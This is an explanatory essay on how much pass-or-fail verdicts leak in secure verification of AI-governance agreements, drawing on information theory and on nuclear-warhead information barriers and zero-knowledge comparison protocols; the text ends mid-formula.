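# What pass-or-fail verdicts reveal in the secure verification of AI systems

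## How a pass-or-fail verdict can leak information

Secure verification of AI systems is the practice of showing an outsider that an AI system follows agreed rules without handing over the system itself. The prover is the party that owns the secret material and claims to follow the rules, and the verifier is the outside party that wants grounds to believe the claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security and applies them to AI, where a prover may be a company or a government, and a verifier may be a government body or a third party. Typically the prover's data goes into a sealed computer or building, software examines it there, and only a short verdict comes out, such as "pass" or "fail". A one-word verdict is usually too short to reveal a secret, but some secrets are only one word long, and a long enough series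 of verdicts can reveal almost anything.

Suppose a data centre may run only approved models, and a verifier wants to know whether it complied last month. The prover refuses to show the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), its code or its customers' data. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who use a large model as a cloud service also have no guarantee that the intended model produced the responses.

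Giving the verifier full access would settle whether the prover is complying, but it would also reveal everything the prover wants to protect. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the security apparatus around his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to gather information on civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets. But Harack and colleagues also note that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid the trade-off. A pass-or-fail verdict is the obvious candidate. Designers of nuclear inspections were the first to try one, with devices that show an inspector only a red or green light.

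### What the system has to do

An acceptable system must pass honest provers, fail cheating ones, and reveal none of the prover's secrets beyond what the verdict is supposed to convey. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet. A box that always shows "pass" passes every honest prover and leaks nothing, a box that always shows "fail" catches every cheat and leaks nothing, and full disclosure clears honest provers and exposes cheats. Meeting all three is difficult, and no real system does so perfectly.

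Designers use several cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. If the data changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. A prover who hands over a hash makes a commitment, because when the data later appears in a sealed facility, a matching hash shows that it is the same data. If the data is easy to guess, the verifier can hash guesses and compare, so a careful prover adds random digits to the data before hashing it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

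*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a hardware-isolated region of a computer that protects code and data even from the machine's own operating system. An attestation is a signed statement that identifies the software the TEE is running, and the signing key is inside the chip. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

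In the data-centre example, verification could start with the devices proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which sit on the data centre's cables, hash everything going in or out, and send the verifier only the hashes. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random and challenge the prover to produce the data behind them. That data would go to a facility that both sides have inspected, which Harack and colleagues call a neutral data centre. Computers there would check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation with the approved model to see whether it produces the recorded output, and release a signed pass or fail.

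Sampling works well for detecting misreported records. If the prover has misreported a share p of the records, k random challenges hit at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues use this formula to calculate that 3,200 challenges detect misreporting of one record in a thousand about 96% of the time, regardless of the amount of traffic.

### Measuring a verdict in bits

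How much does the verifier learn from that one word? It depends on what the verifier expected. If the verifier gave a verdict v the probability p(v) beforehand, the surprisal of v is

log₂(1/p(v)) bits.

A verdict with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of a quarter carries 2. Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible verdicts, weighted by how likely each one is:

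H(V) = Σ p(v) × log₂(1/p(v)).

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that the data centre will fail. A pass then carries log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits of information, and a fail carries log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. The average is 0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.6, or about 0.08 bits. So a prover with a good reputation reveals very little by passing, and most of the average comes from the rare failure.

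Entropy describes the verdict. Leakage concerns the secret, and the usual measure for it is mutual information. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) presents this as the initial uncertainty about the secret minus the uncertainty that remains:

I(S; V) = H(S) − H(S | V).

Here S is the secret and H(S | V) is the verifier's average uncertainty about it after seeing the verdict. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) gives an example in which a secret has four equally likely values, so the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. An output that shows only whether the secret is one particular value leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, the rest of the time. The leakage is 2 − ¾ × 1.58, or 0.81 bits. An output that identifies the value leaks both bits.

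When the secret fully determines the verdict, mutual information equals the verdict's entropy, so the 0.08 bits in the data-centre example is also the leakage. Some of this is information the verifier was entitled to, namely whether the prover kept the rule. Errors in the test reduce the leakage. Suppose the test catches every violation but also fails 1% of honest provers, which is plausible because AI computations do not always replay exactly. About 2% of all verdicts are then fails. The verdict's entropy rises to 0.14 bits, but the verifier learns only about 0.06 bits about whether the prover broke the rule, and the rest is noise. A fail is also weaker evidence, since it means the prover cheated with a probability of only about 50%, whereas a fail from a perfect test would make cheating certain.

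The verifier's expectations can greatly change how much a verdict leaks. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. The guess is almost certainly wrong, so the check leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the same check would leak 1 bit. This way of measuring leaks assumes that the verifier's expectations are sound. A different measure is needed when an inspector has mistaken beliefs, which matters for comparisons of warheads.

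### Why bits do not measure harm

Suppose the rule is that a model must not be able to help anyone build a biological weapon, and outsiders think it is equally likely to pass or fail. A fail gives them exactly one bit of information, but it reveals the secret that the model can help someone build such a weapon. By contrast, a thief who stole a thousand bits of the model's weights would still lack almost all of the model.

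Two faulty systems can also have the same average leakage but pose very different risks. Suppose each guards a 256-bit key. One releases the whole key in one session out of eight, at random, and nothing in the others. The other always releases the first 32 bits. Both leak 32 bits on average, but an attacker has a one-in-eight chance of getting the key from the first system, while the second leaves 224 bits to guess, which is infeasible.

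*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) argues that mutual information is a poor measure of leakage because it was designed for communication channels that are used many times, whereas an attacker may see only one or a few outputs. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, also finds the classic measures unsatisfactory as security guarantees. The alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much the output raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

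By that measure, a pass-or-fail verdict can at most double the chance of a right guess, and a verdict from a list of A answers can multiply it by at most A. Doubling is harmless when the chance of guessing a key is one in 2²⁵⁶, but it makes a guess certain when the chance was already one in two. Researchers can refine this measure with a gain function, which assigns a value to each possible guess so that near misses and partial guesses also count. According to a theorem in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, no gain function can raise the maximum leakage above the min-entropy maximum. The theorem limits only the ratio of gain after the verdict to gain before it, so somebody still has to decide what the secret is worth.

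### The ceiling, and how to reach it

A prover often cannot know what the verifier expects, or even what the test looks for. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons why a verifier might keep its tests secret. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a prover who saw the questions in advance could produce a model that passes them while defeating their purpose. A prover might hesitate to run a secret test on its model's weights, but Baker and colleagues argue that the prover can confirm that the test outputs very little, for example a pass or a fail, which leaves the verifier little bandwidth to extract anything else.

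That bandwidth has an exact limit. The verifier cannot learn more from a verdict than the verdict's own entropy. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(V) − H(V | S), and the second term, the uncertainty about the verdict for someone who already knows the secret, cannot be negative. Entropy in turn is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and then it is the logarithm of their number. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) contains the proof for programs in general: with N possible outputs, the maximum leakage is log N. Now let the verifier ask K questions, each with an answer from a list of A. There are A^K possible series of answers, so

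maximum leakage = log₂(A^K) = K × log₂(A) bits.

Ten pass-or-fail verdicts reveal at most 10 bits about the secret, regardless of the test or the verifier's prior beliefs. This limit holds even if the verifier chooses each test after seeing the previous verdict, because the choice adds no information about the secret beyond what the verdicts already gave.

A verifier reaches the ceiling by picking questions that way. Suppose the secret is the number of chips, from 1 to 1,024, that the prover assigned to a certain project. Either answer to "Is it more than 512?" halves the candidates. If the answer is yes, the verifier next asks whether the number is more than 768; if no, whether it is more than 256. After ten questions, only one number remains. Yes and no were equally likely to the verifier each time, so each answer carried a full bit, compared with 0.08 bits for the routine compliance check.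 Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes the same attack on a secret key, one binary digit per question, so a secret of L bits takes L questions. The paper's defence is to cap the number of questions. With four possible answers per question, a cap of 40 questions limits the leak to 80 bits a session.

A verifier that gets the answer to one yes-or-no question from each verdict would need 16 billion verdicts to read out a model with a billion 16-bit weights, so stealing a model this way is impractical. Smaller secrets are easier to extract. For example, ten verdicts are enough to identify the prover's biggest customer from a list of a thousand companies.

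A series of comparisons can also be a binary search without looking like one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains TEEs with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Each submits a figure to a program, which outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. This single comparison reveals at most one bit. But a millionaire with $3 million who learns that the other is richer now knows that the other has more than $3 million, and one who can play again with invented balances can run a binary search on the other's fortune. Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the inputs were true.

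### Four routes out of a sealed facility

Information about the prover's secrets can leak through what a verdict means, what many verdicts reveal together, signals that accompany a verdict, and faults or refusals to answer.

Someone who knows the rule behind a verdict can learn more from it. If the rule is that a model's training must have used fewer than X operations, a pass shows that the prover's training run stayed below X, which may interest competitors. Shielding and encryption can't prevent this, so the parties would have to agree on a different rule or accept the disclosure.

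Accumulated leakage is easier to manage because the parties can add it up. Forty routine checks at 0.08 bits each leak about 3 bits in total, while forty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can leak 40. The total has to include every session and all verifiers who might share results. Its upper limit depends on the number of possible histories of verdicts. If inspections stop at the first fail, forty pass-or-fail checks have only 41 possible histories (a fail at any one of the forty, or none), and the limit drops from 40 bits to log₂ 41, about 5.4.

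The formula covers only the answers on the agreed list, but a real verdict also has a time of arrival, a message length and usually a signature. If a rigged device can send its "pass" in any of 1,024 distinguishable time slots, the timing can carry 10 bits in addition to the verdict's one. Cankaya and colleagues distinguish such side channels, which exploit a physical feature of the transmission, from steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary data. Steganography can use, for example, the padding bytes that bring a network packet up to its minimum length. A signature can also carry hidden information if the signer can choose among several valid signatures for the same message.

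Even a device that nobody has rigged can leak information through a side channel. Harack and colleagues consider small data centres in shipping containers, which a military could hide while sensors inside keep reporting to the verifier. A verifier that wanted to find them could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and record exactly when each container's readings jump. A few such events from different places would reveal the locations. Sensors with coarser timing would help prevent this. Rowstron suggests that a software auditor always take the same time to answer, for example 20 minutes, though the prototype does not include this.

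Crashes and refusals can also leak information. If a pass-or-fail system can crash, or if the prover can refuse a question, each question has three possible outcomes, and the most that 40 questions can reveal rises from 40 bits to 63. A crash may depend on the secret. For example, a test that runs out of memory only on very large models reveals that the model is very large. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and Harack and colleagues suggest that a container that loses contact for longer than an agreed time should automatically have to be reinspected. Such rules make it harder for cheats to avoid scrutiny by refusing or losing contact, but they also make it awkward for an honest prover to refuse a question that really is too intrusive.

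### Why a bare verdict is hard to believe

An inspector who reads documents can check whether their dates, quantities and names are consistent, so every detail is both a possible leak and a chance to catch a lie. A verifier who receives only a pass-or-fail verdict has no such details to check. The verdict looks the same whether the facility ran the right test on the right model, ran it on a harmless substitute, or ran nothing at all. In Rowstron's system, the verifier never receives any explanation of an answer. The output of a box rigged to show "pass" every time has an entropy of zero. It leaks nothing, and a verifier who thought there was a 1% chance of cheating should still think so afterwards.

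Belief therefore has to rest on who built the machine, which program it ran, and what data it used. The cryptographic tools cover parts of this, each with limits. A commitment ties the test to the prover's original data, provided that someone made sure the hashes covered all of it. Attestation identifies the program, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees fail if the chip maker and the cloud provider collude. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions of the technology against a determined effort by the United States or China. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that reliance on the chip, but they are slow. Anchuri and colleagues say existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for billion-parameter models.

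Checking more records behind a single verdict adds evidence without adding leakage. If the facility released a separate answer for each of the 3,200 random challenges, it could leak up to 3,200 bits. If it releases one verdict, which is a pass only if every record checks out, it can leak at most 1 bit, and a pass is just as convincing. After a fail, though, the verifier cannot tell whether one record was wrong or three thousand, or whether an honest computation failed to replay. Baker and colleagues list several options for ambiguous findings, including requests for clarification, focused investigations and demands for more intrusive checks, and each of these releases more information than the verdict did.

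## Nuclear inspections that show only a red or green light

Arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia have limited nuclear weapons by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A future treaty may limit the warheads themselves. Inspectors would then have to check individual weapons in storage or awaiting dismantlement, as Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. No state has yet attempted to confirm warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, but designers have worked on the problem since the 1980s. In their scenarios, the prover is the state that owns the warhead, usually called the host, and the verifier is the state that sends the inspectors.

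The natural way to test a warhead is to measure its radiation. Isotopes of plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a spectrum, a count of the gamma rays at each energy, shows which isotopes an object contains and in what proportions. A state may regard those proportions as secret. Kowitt and colleagues warn that leaked design details could help others build or improve a weapon, and that a state might lose confidence in its own deterrent if rivals could model its warheads. Unrestricted access would also breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015). The verifier therefore needs a way to draw a conclusion from the spectrum without seeing it.

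### From spectrum to light

An information barrier takes an intrusive measurement but hides nearly all of it from the inspectors. MacArthur (2001) describes a typical design. A gamma-ray spectrometer and a neutron counter, both of which can produce classified data, feed a computer. The computer uses their readings to calculate whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is metal, and its mass and isotope ratio. It then compares the results with unclassified thresholds and switches on a series of green or red lights. The inspectors see only these lights while a classified object is in front of the detectors.

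Specialists call the properties that such a test checks "attributes". An attribute test passes anything that has the agreed properties, so a plain lump of plutonium with a suitable mass and isotope ratio could pass even if it had never been part of a warhead. Adding attributes makes this kind of cheating harder. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a system that checked six attributes, including the plutonium's age and the object's symmetry.

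The alternative is a template, the radiation fingerprint of a warhead that both sides believe to be genuine. The barrier records this fingerprint and later compares other objects with it. The parties don't have to agree on what a warhead contains, because the barrier checks only whether two objects match. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. But the reference warhead has to be genuine, which the parties might arrange by picking one at random from deployed missiles, and someone has to keep the fingerprint secret between inspections. Attribute systems need no stored secrets, and the parties can test them on unclassified samples.

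*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes TRIS, a template device from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. TRIS has two processors in a welded steel container, with a steel plate between them. The "red" processor handles classified data, and the "black" one communicates with the operator.

The operator first records the background radiation with a tungsten shield in front of the detector. The red processor then calibrates the energy scale, using two gamma-ray peaks from a built-in thorium source. With the shield removed, gamma rays from the object strike a sodium iodide crystal, and an analyser sorts the resulting pulses by energy. The red processor merges the spectrum into 17 broad energy groups and compares each with the template. It combines the differences into a single number, the reduced chi-square, which is large when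 the differences exceed what chance and ordinary variation between warheads would produce. If the number is below 4, the object matches. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) put the number of groups at 16 in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, and find it remarkable that so few numbers are enough.

The red processor sends the outcome as an integer code by shining light through pinholes in the steel plate. The black processor looks up the prewritten message for that code and shows it on a four-line display. Only three other kinds of data cross the plate, all cryptographic keys or hashes, and they cross before the red processor reads anything classified. Inspectors therefore learn no more from TRIS's line of text than they would from a lamp.

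### What a threshold gives away

A green light for "more than 2 kilograms of plutonium" reveals a lower bound on the mass. But the United States has already made public that every American plutonium pit (the core of a warhead) contains at least 500 grams, so a green light at that threshold would reveal nothing new about a genuine pit. A higher threshold excludes more decoys but reveals more about genuine pits.

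Suppose the verifier thinks the mass is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 8.5 kilograms. A green light at 2 kilograms cuts this 8-kilogram range to 6.5 and reveals log₂(8/6.5), or about 0.3 bits. If a second test at 4 kilograms shows red, the mass must be between 2 and 4 kilograms, and the two lights together reveal 2 bits. Seven thresholds spaced a kilogram apart, from 1.5 to 7.5, would locate the mass to within a kilogram. They would reveal 3 bits rather than 7, because an object that fails at one threshold also fails at every higher one, leaving only eight possible patterns of lights. A verifier that could choose each threshold after seeing the last result would need only three tests. A treaty therefore protects the prover better if it fixes the threshold in advance.

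Even a fixed threshold can reveal more than a bound, because measurements contain random errors. Suppose the object holds 2.1 kilograms and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 kilograms. A test at 2 kilograms would then show green about 84% of the time. A verifier that knew the size of the error and could repeat the test often enough could estimate the mass from the share of green lights. Tests on many warheads of the same design could also allow this estimate. The risk is small if the true value is far from the threshold, since the light then rarely changes. Otherwise the parties would have to limit the number of measurements too.

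A verdict can also leak information it was not meant to reveal. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, simulated a barrier for a container that should hold caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The prover wants to hide the identity of the second isotope, which is at most 1 bit of information. The barrier counts gamma rays in one energy band and shows "Valid" if the count falls within a set range. The verdict could leak nearly 0.8 bits about the second isotope when the range was wide. A narrow range leaked very little but still gave a reasonable amount of information about whether the object was legitimate. A barrier with a separate range for each permitted isotope leaked a lot at every setting.

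The leakage figures assume the worst case, in which the verifier's prior beliefs let it learn the most from the verdict. For example, a verifier that was sure the container held either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium could infer the isotope from "Valid". Reinhardt and colleagues caution that the best setting depends on the detector, the items and the possible fakes. They also show that a barrier leaks nothing about a secret only if its output is statistically independent of that secret. This independence is hard to achieve when the verdict and the secret both concern the contents of the same warhead.

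### Devices and their trials

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed one of the earliest barriers in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988). The prototype of the early 1990s had a single custom-made digital circuit board with limited functions, according to *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001). CIVET took detailed gamma-ray spectra and kept them from the inspectors. Yan and Glaser say that barriers of this kind generally show only a yes or a no. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* records that the US energy and defence departments used CIVET to verify warheads and components in exercises.

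Sandia's first template device for arms control, in 1997, ran on a laptop and had no tamper protection. It showed that matching could work without revealing classified information, but a laptop is hard to inspect. TRIS followed between 1999 and 2001, and in tests at Pantex, the American warhead plant, it reliably identified several types of weapons and components. These results support the measurement method but provide little evidence about cheating, since the same country owned the warheads and built the equipment.

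The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russian scientists, with support from two American laboratories, designed a device called AVNG to check three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The initiative ended before they finished it, but the two countries later completed the device and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov in Russia, on plutonium reference samples of several kilograms. They ran it in secure mode, with the barrier in place, and in open mode. But nobody ever used it to check that plutonium in Russia's Mayak storage facility came from weapons, which was the purpose such systems had been developed for. Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had converted to unclassified forms, and Yan and Glaser note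 that nobody could then verify where it had come from.

Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, and the United Kingdom, which has them, began designing a barrier together in 2007. It shows a pass if the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold and a fail otherwise. UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports the first field test of two prototypes, in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. At that stage the partners used substitutes for plutonium, such as cobalt-60. In 2012 they tested plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland, and then modified the device to make it more accurate. Tests on standard samples followed in 2014.

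The partners used these results to estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory. They had not yet worked out how to interpret a verdict when inspectors do not know the object's isotope ratio, as in every real inspection. Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the device is a research tool and that using it in practice would be challenging.

A different problem arose in a December 2010 exercise, when Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site to plan, among other things, how to use a radiation detector with a barrier. For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether the detector or the seals would work. They also knew too little about the building to be sure the hosts could not spoof the measurement, and they never developed a suitable inspection strategy.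 Even a perfect barrier would not have solved this, because the inspectors lacked information about the detector's surroundings.

### Certification and authentication

The prover needs certification, a check that the device releases only the agreed result. The verifier needs authentication, a check that the light reflects the object in front of the detector. Each side would prefer to build the device itself. If the verifier built it, the prover would have to worry about a hidden transmitter. Seager and colleagues treat protecting secrets as the more important requirement and conclude that the prover must supply the equipment. But a prover that owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the room could rig it to show green on demand, as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains.

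Inspectors who are suspicious of the device can rarely take it apart afterwards. Once it has measured a classified object, the prover would generally not let them examine it again, according to a chapter by Philippe, Glaser and colleagues in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop. A hidden circuit could therefore switch on during the measurement and never be discovered.

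TRIS has several defences that work before the measurement. The inspector types in a number, and each processor uses it to compute a hash of its own software. The inspector compares the results with those from an identical device whose software is known to be correct. Using a new number each time prevents a rigged device from replaying an old answer. A scanner also takes about ten minutes to examine the welds on the steel container. Their random crystal patterns identify the container, so the scan can show that nobody has swapped or pierced it.

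*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* describes two gaps in these checks: the original analyser was outside the protected container, and one programmable chip inside held data that the software check did not cover. A rigged analyser could have sent a false spectrum to genuine software. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version, which puts the detector together with the red processor and positions the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

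### Why the remedies fall short

Joint design, as in the British-Norwegian project, lets both sides agree on every part and every line of software. The partners wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to see which was easier to authenticate. However, the INMM chapter notes that the prover would probably still supply the parts and load the software, and could secretly develop ways to exploit any weakness it had noticed.

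Random selection makes swapped parts risky for a cheat. If the prover brings ten copies of a circuit, the inspectors can pick one for the measurement and take the other nine apart. It also works in the other direction. In a scheme that Kowitt and colleagues cite, the verifier supplies n copies, the prover destroys all but two in testing, and the inspection uses those two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at

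p = 2 / [n(n − 1)],

or about 2% for ten copies. This is the chance that the two survivors are one particular pair, so it fits a verifier that has rigged exactly two copies and needs both to survive. If one rigged copy is enough to leak a secret, its chance of surviving is 2/n, or 20% for ten copies.

Selection also helps only if the people who take the spare copies apart can recognise a rigged one. The INMM chapter describes hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip. A manufacturer could make some of them by altering the impurities that control how a transistor works, and inspection at the time could not reliably detect such changes. Others could depend on temperature or ageing, and a test that does not reproduce those conditions would miss them.

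Simpler equipment has fewer places to hide a back door. In *Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, Karpius and Williams (1999) looked for the minimum hardware that could measure plutonium attributes and discussed the trade-off between easy authentication and flexible operation. Researchers at Princeton used the 6502, a 1970s processor found in early home computers, which is simple enough for scientists to check every transistor. In *Hardware Security at the Limit*, Glaser (2018) adds that the chip's designers never imagined it in a weapons inspection, which makes a hidden back door less likely. Someone still has to authenticate the software and make sure nobody has substituted a modern copy of the chip.

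*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes a newer approach, in which the prover supplies the red hardware and the verifier supplies the software that runs on it. Each side would also bring its own black processor. The prover would then control the physical channels through which secrets might escape, and the verifier would know how the device is supposed to calculate the result. But the verifier would still depend on the prover's hardware to run that software faithfully.

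No government has relied on any of these remedies in a treaty inspection of warheads. Glaser concluded in 2018 that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system, and Princeton University (2020) rates the authentication and certification of barriers as "extremely difficult". Princeton's researchers have designed competing methods, so they have some stake in this judgment. But Brotz and colleagues at Sandia, which has developed barriers for decades, also describe trust in the measurement system as a major remaining challenge. Trust is hard to establish because a modern chip has millions of transistors too small for X-ray images to show, and testing can find a flaw but cannot prove that there are none. The INMM chapter says the British-Norwegian project showed that strong barriers are possible, but expresses doubt that any electronic one could convince a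 truly sceptical party.

### A barrier without digital electronics

In May 2026, Kowitt and colleagues reported on a barrier with no processor or software. They built it from about 500 ordinary resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors, most of them large enough to X-ray, cut open or test one at a time. Only 15 of these components handle the raw signal from the detector.

The device measures how an object absorbs neutrons. A generator fires short pulses of neutrons through the object at a detector about two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so a neutron's energy can be worked out from its arrival time. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts, which take about 56 microseconds to reach the detector. A capacitor that charges at a constant rate serves as the clock, and its voltage opens a gate that lets the detector's signals through only from 54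 to 58 microseconds after each pulse. A row of small lights shows the neutron count in binary.

The team then repeated the count between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium absorbs no more strongly than usual. The second count guards against a cheat who replaces the uranium-235 with something that blocks neutrons of all energies. Dividing the first count rate by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

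The team used highly enriched uranium, which is mostly uranium-235, to represent a genuine warhead, and depleted uranium, which contains very little, to represent a fake. The ratios were 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in a billion trials. The enriched figure combines three runs, but the depleted figure comes from only one. The team also left out a day when the neutron generator was unstable. After they corrected that day's results with a digital instrument, the ratios were 0.382 ± 0.013 and 0.465 ± 0.019, a gap in the same direction but only about 3.6 standard errors wide.

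The test was also much easier than a real inspection would be. The objects were thin, flat pieces of uranium at opposite extremes of enrichment, whereas a warhead has a complicated shape and a careful cheat would choose a closer imitation. The team has not tried plutonium or a fake with the wrong shape. They acknowledge that someone could insert a rigged component during manufacture or shipping, and they have not worked out how to certify the parts. The detector, its power supply, the cables and the neutron generator also need authentication. Because the circuit has no software, measuring a different isotope means physically adjusting it.

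Unlike the earlier devices, this one gives the inspectors numbers, and they apply a statistical test that both sides have agreed on. The counter has 16 binary digits, so two readings could carry up to 32 bits, compared with 1 bit for a red or green light. Much of that would be random noise, but the counts also depend on the object's design. To hide the design, the prover places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the neutron beam, a technique borrowed from physical zero-knowledge methods. The inspectors can still compare two objects measured through the same foil, but they cannot separate the foil's absorption from the warhead's.

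## Warhead comparisons that avoid recording the secret

An electronic information barrier records a warhead's secrets and then has to hide them. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secrets. Inspectors can look at every detector reading, because the readings for a genuine warhead show only an agreed number plus random noise.

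Glaser, Barak and Goldston explained the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). A prover wants to show that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. The verifier picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. If they do, the tenth pair probably matches too. The prover then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and the verifier counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, so were the numbers in the bags. The totals reveal almost nothing about those numbers, because the verifier doesn't know how many marbles the buckets held to begin with. In a later version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the prover starts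 the detectors at carefully chosen counts instead of random ones.

### A comparison with three detectors

A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and detectors behind it count those that get through. Some parts block more neutrons than others, so the counts form an image, much like an X-ray. This image is the secret. Before the inspection, the prover exposes each detector to neutrons until it holds a "preload", which is an agreed total minus the count expected behind a genuine warhead. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000:

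| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead (secret) | 400 | 700 | 550 |
| Preload (secret) | 600 | 300 | 450 |
| Final reading, genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Final reading, fake that blocks fewer neutrons in the middle | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives the same flat reading that detectors without preloads would give in an empty room. Real counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count, or about 32 here. The fake's extra 100 neutrons put it about three standard deviations above the expected count, which is suspicious but not conclusive. Longer exposures would make the test more sensitive.

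The noise must not reveal the secret either. If the prover could load exactly 600 counts into detector 1, only the 400 neutrons from the warhead would vary. Inspectors could then work out the secret 400 from the standard deviation of repeated readings, which would be 20 instead of 32. Preloading with real neutrons avoids this because the preload also varies randomly. The final readings vary just as they would if all 1,000 counts had come from an unobstructed beam, so the inspectors could have produced equivalent numbers themselves with a random number generator.

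Each detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid, and it needs no electronics. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay, so a second exposure adds to the first. Pressure turns them back into droplets, so inspectors can reuse some of the tubes after the inspection to check that they work. A prover can allow this because the tubes hold no secrets after a successful match, whereas a used information barrier may still hold classified data.

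### How a random choice catches a cheat

A cheating prover could prepare a preload that suits the fake. In the example, 600, 200 and 450 would make the fake read 1,000 everywhere. The prover therefore has to bring two preloads, one for the warhead under inspection and one for a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe to be genuine. The inspectors decide at random which preload goes with which object. If they swap the two, the middle reading is 1,100 for the fake and 900 for the genuine warhead.

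A cheating prover therefore has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 3% chance in five. The prover might try to avoid this gamble by setting both middle preloads to 250. The genuine warhead would then read 950 and the fake 1,050, each only 1.6 standard deviations from 1,000. This would also fail over ten repetitions, because the deviation would grow to 500 while the noise grew only to 100.

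Testing many warheads together saves repetition. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give the example of 25 warheads that a prover claims are identical to a reference. With 26 preloads assigned at random, a prover who hides one fake has a 96% chance of being caught. This assumes that a mismatch always shows. If a mismatch can go unnoticed with probability β, the prover's best chance of escaping with n objects, including the reference, is

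1/n + β × (1 − 1/n).

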